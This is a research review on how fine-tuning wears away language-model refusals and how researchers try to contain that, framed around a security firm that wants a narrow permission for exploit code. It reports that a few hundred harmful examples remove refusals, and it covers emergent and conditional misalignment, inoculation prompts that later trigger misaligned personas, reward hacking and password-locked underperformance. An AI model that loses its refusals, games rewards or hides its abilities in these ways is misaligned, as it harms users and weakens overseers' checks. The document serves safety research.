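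Most of the damage appeared under jailbreaks, so testing only plain requests would have understated it. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Llama-2's average rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on one set of plain requests and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one of the jailbreak sets.

During training, Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction at regular intervals and compared it with the original at every layer:

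cos θ = (r_before · r_after) / (‖r_before‖ ‖r_after‖)

A value of 1 means the direction has not moved. The direction drifted in all three models, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output. It was sharpest during the first of ten passes through the data. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's errors are largest at the start, so training changes the weights most then.

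To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + α Σ |r̂ᵀx_now − r̂ᵀx_start|

Here x_start is the activation for a token of the training answer before fine-tuning, x_now is the activation for the same token at the current step, and r̂ is the original refusal direction. The sum runs over all layers and answer tokens. If one projection moves from 2 to 2.5 and α is 0.2, that adds 0.1 to the penalty. Changes at right angles to r̂ add no penalty, so the model can still learn the task.

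The table gives average compliance with harmful requests and accuracy on the reasoning task:

| Training | Llama-2-7B: complies | Task | Llama-3-8B: complies | Task | Qwen2-7B: complies | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
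| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Strong early penalty plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

A strong penalty throughout training preserved refusals better than a weak one but reduced the gains on the task, so Du and colleagues used it only early in training. The safety examples also helped, but without the penalty, Llama-2's compliance rate was still 35.3%.

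Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change what a model writes when it doesn't refuse, which a count of refusals would not show. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, that produced a threat to kill someone for voting. The original model produced nothing similar in the same tests.

### Does drift cause the loss of refusal?

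Du and colleagues think drift is one of the main causes of the loss of refusal, because the penalty reduced both. But the penalty also limits how much training can change the model. They did not test whether the same penalty along a random direction would also preserve some refusals, as it might have.

The cosine also doesn't fully measure changes in refusal, because it ignores length. Suppose harmful prompts lie 5 units further along r̂ than harmless ones before training, and only 1 unit further afterwards. The cosine is still 1, but the model may have stopped refusing. Conversely, the direction may rotate while later layers adapt, so the model refuses as reliably as before.

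*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the question of whether similarity to the original refusal direction tracks harmful compliance from the question of whether the direction extracted after fine-tuning still controls refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes several ways fine-tuning could weaken refusal. It might move the activations for harmful prompts away from the region that triggers refusal, or alter the region itself. The changes the new task requires might also interfere with refusal directly.

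*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that steering a fine-tuned model to restore the lost component along the original refusal direction repairs it only partially at best. In a Llama model fine-tuned on a small number of examples, the best steering result brought the refusal rate back to 0.37, compared with 0.92 before fine-tuning. The change in the weights was 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random one. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction captures very little of any change, so most of the weight change lay outside the refusal direction.

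*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a more permanent repair by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights. The steering result suggests that this repair might also be incomplete. Drift probably contributes to the loss of refusal, but a stable cosine would not prove that an exception had stayed local.

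### When learned compliance stays local

Learned compliance seems to spread less when a narrow rule is enough to fit the training examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it tended to refuse because of alarming words. They used two versions of the training data, one with a fixed surface cue marking the alarming words and one without. With the cue, the model could fit the examples by learning to ignore those words wherever the cue appeared.

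Before training, the model refused 94% of the set with the cue and 91% of the set without it. After training, it complied with 5% of harmful test requests in the first case and 69% in the second.

The effect also depended on how much refusal the training had to overcome. In another version without a cue, the model had initially refused only 33% of the training requests, and after training it complied with just 11% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance, but a gap of 64 percentage points is much less likely to be.

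This is encouraging for the security firm, because its examples could carry a consistent cue, such as a sentence stating the permission. But the cue in this experiment was unrelated to whether a request was legitimate, and a rule based on such a cue would be no safer than one tied to the firm's name. The training requests were also harmless, so the experiment shows how answering can spread from harmless requests to harmful ones, but not how it spreads from one harmful topic to another.

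### Training on harmful answers

Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful answers can remove most of a model's refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) took models that can write code and fine-tuned them on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. On a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, compliance rose from 8% to 98% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 25% to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31% to 97% in Llama-3.2-3B.

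After fine-tuning, the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Tian and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last prompt token, using 300 requests of each kind, and the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. This agrees with the earlier result from Zhao and colleagues.

However, Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of a model, so the probes could have found the harm information even if it had moved. In five models, they measured the angle between the harmfulness directions before and after fine-tuning. It averaged 54 degrees, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 69 degrees, a cosine of about 0.36. Any part of the model that still depends on the old direction would receive a much weaker signal after such a rotation. This could explain why the models stopped refusing, although Tian and colleagues did not test it.

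Fine-tuning on general harmful requests also weakened refusal of harmful code requests. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one covering harmful requests in general. The general set led to the highest compliance on all three harmful-code tests, at 92% to 98%, compared with 8% to 31% for the original model. This comparison doesn't test spread in the other direction, from exploit code to fraud, which is what the security firm's developer needs to know about. Loss of refusal may also spread more easily from a varied set of harmful requests than from a uniform one, because no narrow rule covers the varied set.

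Some refusals became more common after training on harmful answers. The five models fully refused an average of 59% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest, up from 4%. A uniform cut in refusal scores would have reduced these refusals as well, so the training apparently disrupted the models in ways that a single score does not capture.

Many replies also began as refusals and then turned harmful. After training on code-related examples, one model did this on 83 of 110 harmful requests. Even when the model's probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%, 22 of 32 replies turned harmful. A test that detects refusals by matching phrases would miss many of these harmful replies.

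### Weights that different harms share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, as distinct from those that make it refuse, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They gave each weight W a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score I of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores but kept those that were also important for harmless tasks.

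Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The effect persisted when the researchers also disabled refusal, and the models then often produced incoherent text. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

Weights that the researchers identified from one category of harm also contributed to harmful answers in other categories. For example, removing the weights they found using malware requests reduced harmful answers about hate speech and physical harm. This supports the worry about exceptions, because training a model to write exploit code could strengthen weights that also help it write other harmful content.

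This inference is indirect because a permission only has to lift a refusal. If the model still refuses to help with fraud, users can't take advantage of its stronger ability to write fraudulent text. A more relevant result is that refusal occupies a small part of the network. Removing refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them from all layers. With refusal this concentrated, training on one topic could more easily disturb refusals on others, although weights in the same layers may still serve different topics.

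The edit also affected harmless requests on related subjects. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Two Qwen models usually answered, but often apologised first. The developer would therefore have to check for new refusals as well as for leakage.

### Emergent misalignment

The effects of narrow training can also spread in a way that has little to do with refusal. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues build on this work with a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. When a user told the model she had had enough of her husband, it suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

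The message was harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse. Tests for emergent misalignment measure whether a model volunteers harmful advice in response to ordinary questions, whereas tests of refusal measure whether it helps people who ask for something harmful. A model could refuse every request for exploit code and still give malicious advice about a marriage. Orgad and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions and had a judge model score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment, scored above 50 for coherence, and was outside the subject of the training data.

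These scores depend on the measurement method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which reports refusal separately from misaligned behavior, cites work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the ratings of identical answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few well-behaved training examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A developer who saw an exception stay local, or saw its leakage disappear after a little extra training, would have to rule out similar artefacts.

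Ordinary training on a narrow task doesn't easily avoid changing behavior elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar when the original activations overlapped more. They also tried 29 schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, on one model and one subject. No schedule let the model learn the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

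### Learning the narrow behavior without the spread

Orgad and colleagues trained a model on a narrow behavior and prevented much of its spread by changing the model before training. They first fine-tuned a copy on 5,000 examples of bad advice and used its answers to another 1,000 prompts to identify the weights that supported the behavior. Then they removed those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

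The altered model learned to give the bad advice as well as an unaltered model did, but showed less misalignment on unrelated questions. The weights again overlapped between subjects. In most cases, removing the weights identified from one kind of bad advice also reduced how far misalignment spread to unrelated questions after training on another kind. Removing random weights did not help.

The study's more hopeful finding is that researchers can remove a small set of weights and the model can still learn the narrow behavior without them. The same kind of sharing that lets harmful behavior spread gives researchers this small set to remove. The security firm's developer would want a similar result, in which the model learns to provide exploit code and nothing else changes.

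But training on bad advice differs from training on an exception to refusal. Removing the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, which suggests that harmful answers and emergent misalignment depend largely on different weights. Nobody has shown that this method would let a model learn one harmful topic while still refusing the rest. The method can also damage other abilities. In one Qwen model, removing weights identified from reckless advice about extreme sports significantly reduced performance on coding tasks, which would make the method a poor choice for a security firm.

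In Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the weights for harmful answers became easier to separate from general ability as the models grew. But Orgad and colleagues warn that different harmful abilities also overlap more in larger models, so a change aimed at one may be more likely to affect the others.

### Adding refusals to the training data

A developer could train a model on both the exception and refusals of other requests. Du and colleagues tested something similar by adding 100 examples of harmful compliance to Llama-2's reasoning and dialogue data. Average compliance with harmful requests was 67.1%, compared with 61.2% without the harmful examples. With the strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples, compliance was 15.2%, and accuracy on the reasoning task stayed at 66.6%.

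Tian and colleagues obtained a large effect with only eight extra prompts. Their method, SafeHold, trains on the 300 harmful answers while also training the model to refuse eight fixed harmful requests:

L = L_data + 0.6 L_anchor + L_refusal

L_data is the ordinary loss on the 300 harmful answers. L_anchor penalises changes in the model's first-token probabilities when it replies to the eight requests, and L_refusal trains the model to write a full refusal of each. Across five models and three harmful-code tests, average compliance was 23% with SafeHold and 95% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful answers.

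Both parts of the protection were necessary for this result. With L_anchor alone, average compliance was still 72%, and with L_refusal alone it was 43%. Protecting the first token was not enough, probably because many replies began as refusals and then became harmful.

The original models had complied with 52% of the harmful-code requests, so the protected ones refused more than before, even though their training data contained 300 harmful answers. Tian and colleagues wanted a defence against malicious customers, and this is a good result for that purpose. But the eight refusals may have cancelled the exception along with the leakage, which would be a problem for a developer trying to add a permission. The evaluation covered harmful code, harmless borderline prompts and ordinary programming, but not new requests like the 300 in the training data.

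Du and colleagues also treated the harmful examples as an attack to resist. Their results and SafeHold's make it plausible that refusals can survive training on harmful compliance, but don't show whether the model would still provide what the developer meant to allow. The matched pairs suggested earlier would test this more directly.

### A missing experiment

No published study appears to fine-tune a model to answer one category of harmful requests and then measure its refusals in each of the others. For the security firm, such a study would train a model only on exploit code, compare its refusals of requests about fraud, weapons and privacy violations before and after training, and check that it answers new exploit requests.

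The closest result comes from removing a refusal direction rather than training on an exception. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), an intervention aimed at cybersecurity cut refusals in that domain from 100% to 7%. The model still refused 44% of requests involving privacy violations, the most closely related of the other domains. How well the intervention could separate a domain from related ones depended partly on how distinct that domain was in the model's representations and in the dataset's labels.

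The exception also covered only part of cybersecurity. The model mainly answered requests similar to the examples the researchers had used to find the direction. An exception can therefore miss part of its intended topic even when the model no longer reliably refuses requests on a neighbouring one.

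## Does stating the permission during training keep it contained?

The developer could also add a statement to each exploit request in the training data that the firm is authorized to test the network, so the model would learn to write the code together with the reason for writing it. Researchers have tried something similar to reduce emergent misalignment, changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior becomes acceptable. These models usually do well on standard tests. But they can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training prompts, and may then do worse things than those prompts allowed.

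### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues' original study of emergent misalignment included an educational control dataset. Its answers contained the same insecure code as the main dataset, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on the control showed no broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated reason explained the code, so the training gave no sign of malice.

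Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test with prompts closer to the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and asked it the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, on subjects such as boredom, money and gender roles. The model gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added text to each question saying that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same added text, so the text alone doesn't explain the result.

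Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment. It was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned under the educational framing.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational dataset gave many reasons for wanting insecure code. Inoculation prompting usually adds one fixed instruction to the training prompts, requesting or permitting the unwanted behavior, and leaves it out when the model is in use. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish". Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

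They then trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. If a model assigns probability q to the next token of a training answer, the loss for that token is −ln q, and the push to raise the token's score is proportional to 1 − q. If q is, for example, 0.02 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.4, so there is less pressure to change the model's behavior in general.

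If this explanation is right, the prompt has to describe the behavior. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention them failed to. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally worked better during training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts drew out the behavior.

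Stating a permission in the training data might do little to contain it if the model still refuses even when given that permission. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech, but the model refused to produce any even when the prompt told it to. The inoculation then failed to stop the model from learning the behavior. The same could happen with a chat model that refuses to write exploit code despite the firm's permission. The developer could check for this before training by putting the permission in the prompt and counting refusals.

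Inoculating a model against general malice also doesn't contain the specific behavior it was trained on. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the training prompt was absent, perhaps because that prompt described malice rather than insecure code. In the firm's case, the equivalent would be a model that generally behaves well but writes exploit code for strangers.

A prompt that names the specific act may contain it better than a general one. Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that cheats by passing only the given test. When the training prompt asked for exactly that kind of code, the models cheated less on ordinary requests afterwards. Mallen, a co-author, notes that this seems to conflict with work at Anthropic, where more general prompts were enough in reinforcement learning.

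### Anthropic's results in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens the ones that score well. Models sometimes learn to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task properly. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's production training in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

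These figures come from tests without the inoculation prompt. They show that the bad behavior spread less to other contexts, but not how the model behaves when the permission is present.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that misalignment can depend on context. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, their reward-hacking models behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

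They also tried a version closer to the security firm's plan, adding the permission to existing transcripts and fine-tuning a model on them. The misalignment still spread, especially in agent tasks. So the success in reinforcement learning may not carry over to a developer who fine-tunes on a fixed set of written examples.

### Poisonous fish recipes

A model can also learn where a behavior applies from the subject of its training data, without any stated permission. Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset in which fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, while all other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it an ordinary and a sea-related version of each standard question.

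The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the prompts. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Neither prompt asks for a recipe, so the bad behavior had spread from fish dishes to other subjects related to the sea. The training data contained no harmless answers about fish or the sea, which might have limited the behavior to recipes.

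In GPT-4.1, misalignment also appeared outside sea-related prompts. Even with only 10% poisonous recipes in its training data, the model gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions.

Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

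Further training on harmless data also reduced the conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, previously trained only on insecure code, on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its misalignment rate was then close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction, which is about ten times higher but far below the rates the mixtures produced.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

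Inoculated models can give misaligned answers under prompts that seem unrelated to the permission. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned answers in a model they had trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models the same way and found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also had this effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code became misaligned under the harmless prompts.

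In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. The 90 examples shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in that format. The researchers also trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies when they had no system prompt.

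Restoring the training prompt brought the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many replies. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random training seed ranged from never calling themselves Hitler to doing so in up to 90% of replies.

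The boundary was much tighter with a different training prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have done. In every training run, the persona then appeared only under prompts very close to the training prompt. The security firm's developer would therefore have reason to try several wordings of the permission, train more than one model with each, and test every model separately.

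### A narrow permission with broad effects

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a permission with a clearly stated limit. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 wrong answers to trivia questions, instructing it in the training prompt to give obviously wrong answers to trivia and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They then asked it the eight standard questions, none of which is trivia.

The researchers tested whether it matters who wrote the training answers. Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own answers, as in much reinforcement learning, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere. In one version, GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, and in the other, on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. A model learns almost nothing from exact copies of its usual output, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a".

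With the exact training prompt in place, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after off-policy training and 11.6% after on-policy training. After on-policy training, the model gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt, which asked for obvious answers to trivia, or under an opposite one, which asked for right answers.

On-policy training therefore confined GPT-4.1's misconduct much more closely to the context, but it only halved the misconduct inside it. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B.

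Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, 18.4% of its replies under the training prompt were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the answers came from a model that had reasoned before replying and the reasoning was included. They suggest that the reasoning provided further explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wanted them. But when they removed the reasoning and kept the same answers, the rate was still only 6.3%, which means that much of the improvement had some other cause.

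In the trivia experiment, as in the firm's case, the permission named one act and excluded everything else. Some of the model's behavior still changed across the whole context, as with the context cut in the earlier worked example. If a permission for exploit code worked the same way, the statement that authorises the firm's tests could also make the model more willing to help the firm with fraud.

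The comparison has limits. Even in the off-policy version, more than three-quarters of the answers under the training prompt were not misaligned, so the model mostly followed the exclusion. The training data also contained no examples of the model answering other questions truthfully under that prompt, so only the prompt's wording showed where the permission ended. Matched examples of this kind might have taught the model that boundary.

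There is also evidence that a narrow result is possible but harder to learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) taught a model a narrow form of misalignment by adding a penalty for changes in its output. The general form fitted the training data better and held up better when they disturbed the model. This is a reason to expect ordinary training to favour the broad version unless something in the data or the loss opposes it.

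### Where the context ends

The prompts that bring back bad behavior are hard to guess from their wording, but the model's activations give some indication. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5 models against bad advice on subjects such as medicine and finance. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For each of many other system prompts t, they computed

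s(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last prompt token, before the model starts its reply, and μ is the average activation at that position over the training examples. A high s(t) means the prompt puts the model in nearly the same state as the training prompt did.

This activation score had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers in the smaller model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter model. Text similarity between the prompts correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the inoculated behavior was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 for the activation score and slightly negative for text similarity.

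The score resembles p in the worked example, which measured how far the model recognised the firm's context. A developer with access to the activations could use it to pick out suspicious prompts for testing. Kwon and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations changes the behavior, so the similarity may not cause the behavior.

A developer might try to avoid accidental matches by marking the context with a word that appears nowhere else. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents describing AI systems that may misbehave in this mode but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice and stated in the system prompts that it was in quarantine mode.

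Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special documents. Its average misalignment on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well. The researchers then told the model it was in various modes, using ordinary words in place of the invented token:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
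|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" removed nearly all the protection, and even "sandbox" removed much of it. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave the same low rates. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, telling the model it was not in quarantine mode often brought out the bad behavior too.

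This matters to the security firm because anyone can type common words such as "authorised" and "penetration test". The developers intended the invented token to have only the meaning they gave it, but the behaviour trained in its context still leaked outside it.

Some methods reduce the number of triggers. Riché and colleagues train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behavior, attach these weights during fine-tuning in place of a prompt, and remove them afterwards. The simplest version of this method left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding self-report examples to inoculated training data made misalignment in GPT-4.1 spread less to related prompts.

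These methods aim to remove the behavior, but a permission has to preserve it under the right conditions. For example, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that trains an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the training prompt is restored. Applied to the security firm's model, this would remove the permission along with the accidental triggers.

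Inoculation can leave a model with some protection even when the training prompt is present. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and some of that protection remained with the training prompt in place.

### How the test affects the result

Part of the apparent success of inoculation may come from testing a model with a different prompt from the one used in training. Riché and Warncke argue this from seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model may learn to behave badly whenever the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt means, and a test without the prompt would then miss the bad behavior. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that describe the behavior work better than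 placebo prompts in several of the studies above.

The standard questions also have a problem, which came to light in a dispute about interleaving, the practice of mixing harmless examples into the harmful training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that well-chosen harmless examples were the best defence it tested. In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary safe data into the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. General misalignment was 12.7% with 1% of this data and 0.5% with 50%, while misalignment on the training subject itself stayed at about 51%. Other researchers disagreed about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment at all.

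*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced much of the disagreement to the benchmark. Its standard questions are very short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the harmless data explained the conflicting results, but the study found a region in the model's activations that predicted which harmless data would reduce emergent misalignment. Rewriting the data to fall within that region did so in both models.

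Prompt length could also explain some of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues measured, since their educational framing made every question longer. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model stayed well behaved under a system prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, even though that prompt is longer than "You write secure code". Still, a developer who tests a permission with and without its text should also test a neutral text of the same length as a control.

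### From misaligned answers to refusals

Most of these experiments measure misaligned answers, not refusals, and either can change without the other. They therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a permission would weaken refusals.

A few of the studies measured refusals using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models gave slightly more harmful replies than models trained on the same insecure code without inoculation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the study by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation slightly reduced harmful compliance in two models trained to reward hack and increased it in a third, Qwen2.5-7B. Inoculation made no significant difference in models trained on toxic Reddit replies.

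These results suggest that stating a permission in the training data doesn't reliably protect refusals and may sometimes weaken them. Because the results are overall scores, they can't show whether refusals fell more on one topic than on another. Wichers and colleagues propose adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions. For the security firm, some of those examples would have to include the permission statement and still end in a refusal, as in the matched pairs suggested earlier.

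## Can a model be taught who may ask for what?

Several research groups have trained models on examples of requests that a user may make and similar requests that the user may not make. The trivia experiment on inoculation did not include examples of forbidden requests.

Models trained on examples with and without valid permission follow permission labels closely and mostly refuse when the label is missing or wrong. But most of this training taught models new refusals instead of exceptions to existing ones, and few of the tests included convincing false credentials.

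### A written check before the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to check a user's permission in writing before answering. Every user has one or more permission labels, and so does every question, retrieved document and software tool. The user may have an answer only if

C_question ∪ C_documents ∪ C_tools ⊆ C_user

which means that the user's labels must include every label the task requires. For the security firm, a question about exploit code might require the label "cyber". If the answer also drew on a document labelled "client network", the firm's employee would need both.

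The user's labels go into the system prompt, where the user can't edit them. The model first writes which labels the task requires, then which labels the user has, and then whether they match. Only after this does it answer or refuse:

P(check, answer | input) = P(check | input) × P(answer | input, check)

The answer therefore depends on the written decision as well as on the original labels.

Li and colleagues trained each model on questions paired with different user labels. If the user had the required label, the training text contained a favourable decision and an answer. If the user only had a label for something else, it contained an unfavourable decision and a refusal. Users with no credentials had a "public" label, and the models learned to refuse them by default. This is the kind of contrast suggested earlier for the firm.

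### How well the labels work

One of the five test sets was WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A user with the cybersecurity label could have those questions answered but not the ones on biology, which is close to the permission the firm needs. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions without labels:

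| Model | Accuracy, right label | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Answered despite wrong label | Answered despite public label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.6% | 61.8% | 0.14% | 6.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |

With 732 test questions, 0.14% is about one question. The smallest model did worst with public users, although refusing them doesn't require comparing labels.

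Across all five test sets, the models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. For authorised users, accuracy on phone commands was less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, which had 57 subject labels, the loss was between 3 and 10 points.

Li and colleagues tested the models on new questions, but not with user labels that were absent from training, as a new customer's might be. WMDP has three subjects and four possible user labels, so a model could memorise all twelve combinations without learning a general rule. Memorising seems a less likely explanation for the results on COVID-QA, which had 1,234 labels.

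They tested eight kinds of adversarial rewording, including misrepresentation and appeals to authority. Llama and Mistral answered at most 0.27% of the unauthorised questions under any of them. Qwen still answered between 4% and 9% of public users' unauthorised questions under seven of the eight. These attacks changed the user's message but not the system prompt, so they didn't test a forged label.

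The study also provides little evidence about the general disposition to refuse. Before training, the models refused almost none of these questions, so the training added refusals, whereas the firm's developer has to remove one that already exists. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models still refused ordinary harmful requests after training, and teaching a model to answer questions about hazardous biology for some users might have weakened those refusals.

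### Passwords and keys

Earlier designs used a secret phrase in place of labels. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model had but didn't display. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to do their best at tasks such as coding and mathematics when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model's poor answers when it didn't. The locked models gave bad answers instead of declining, so the study did not measure refusal.

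Of the training examples meant to produce poor answers, 80% contained a wrong password and 20% contained no password. Some of the wrong passwords were random strings, and others were ordinary sentences, a few of them close in meaning to the real password.

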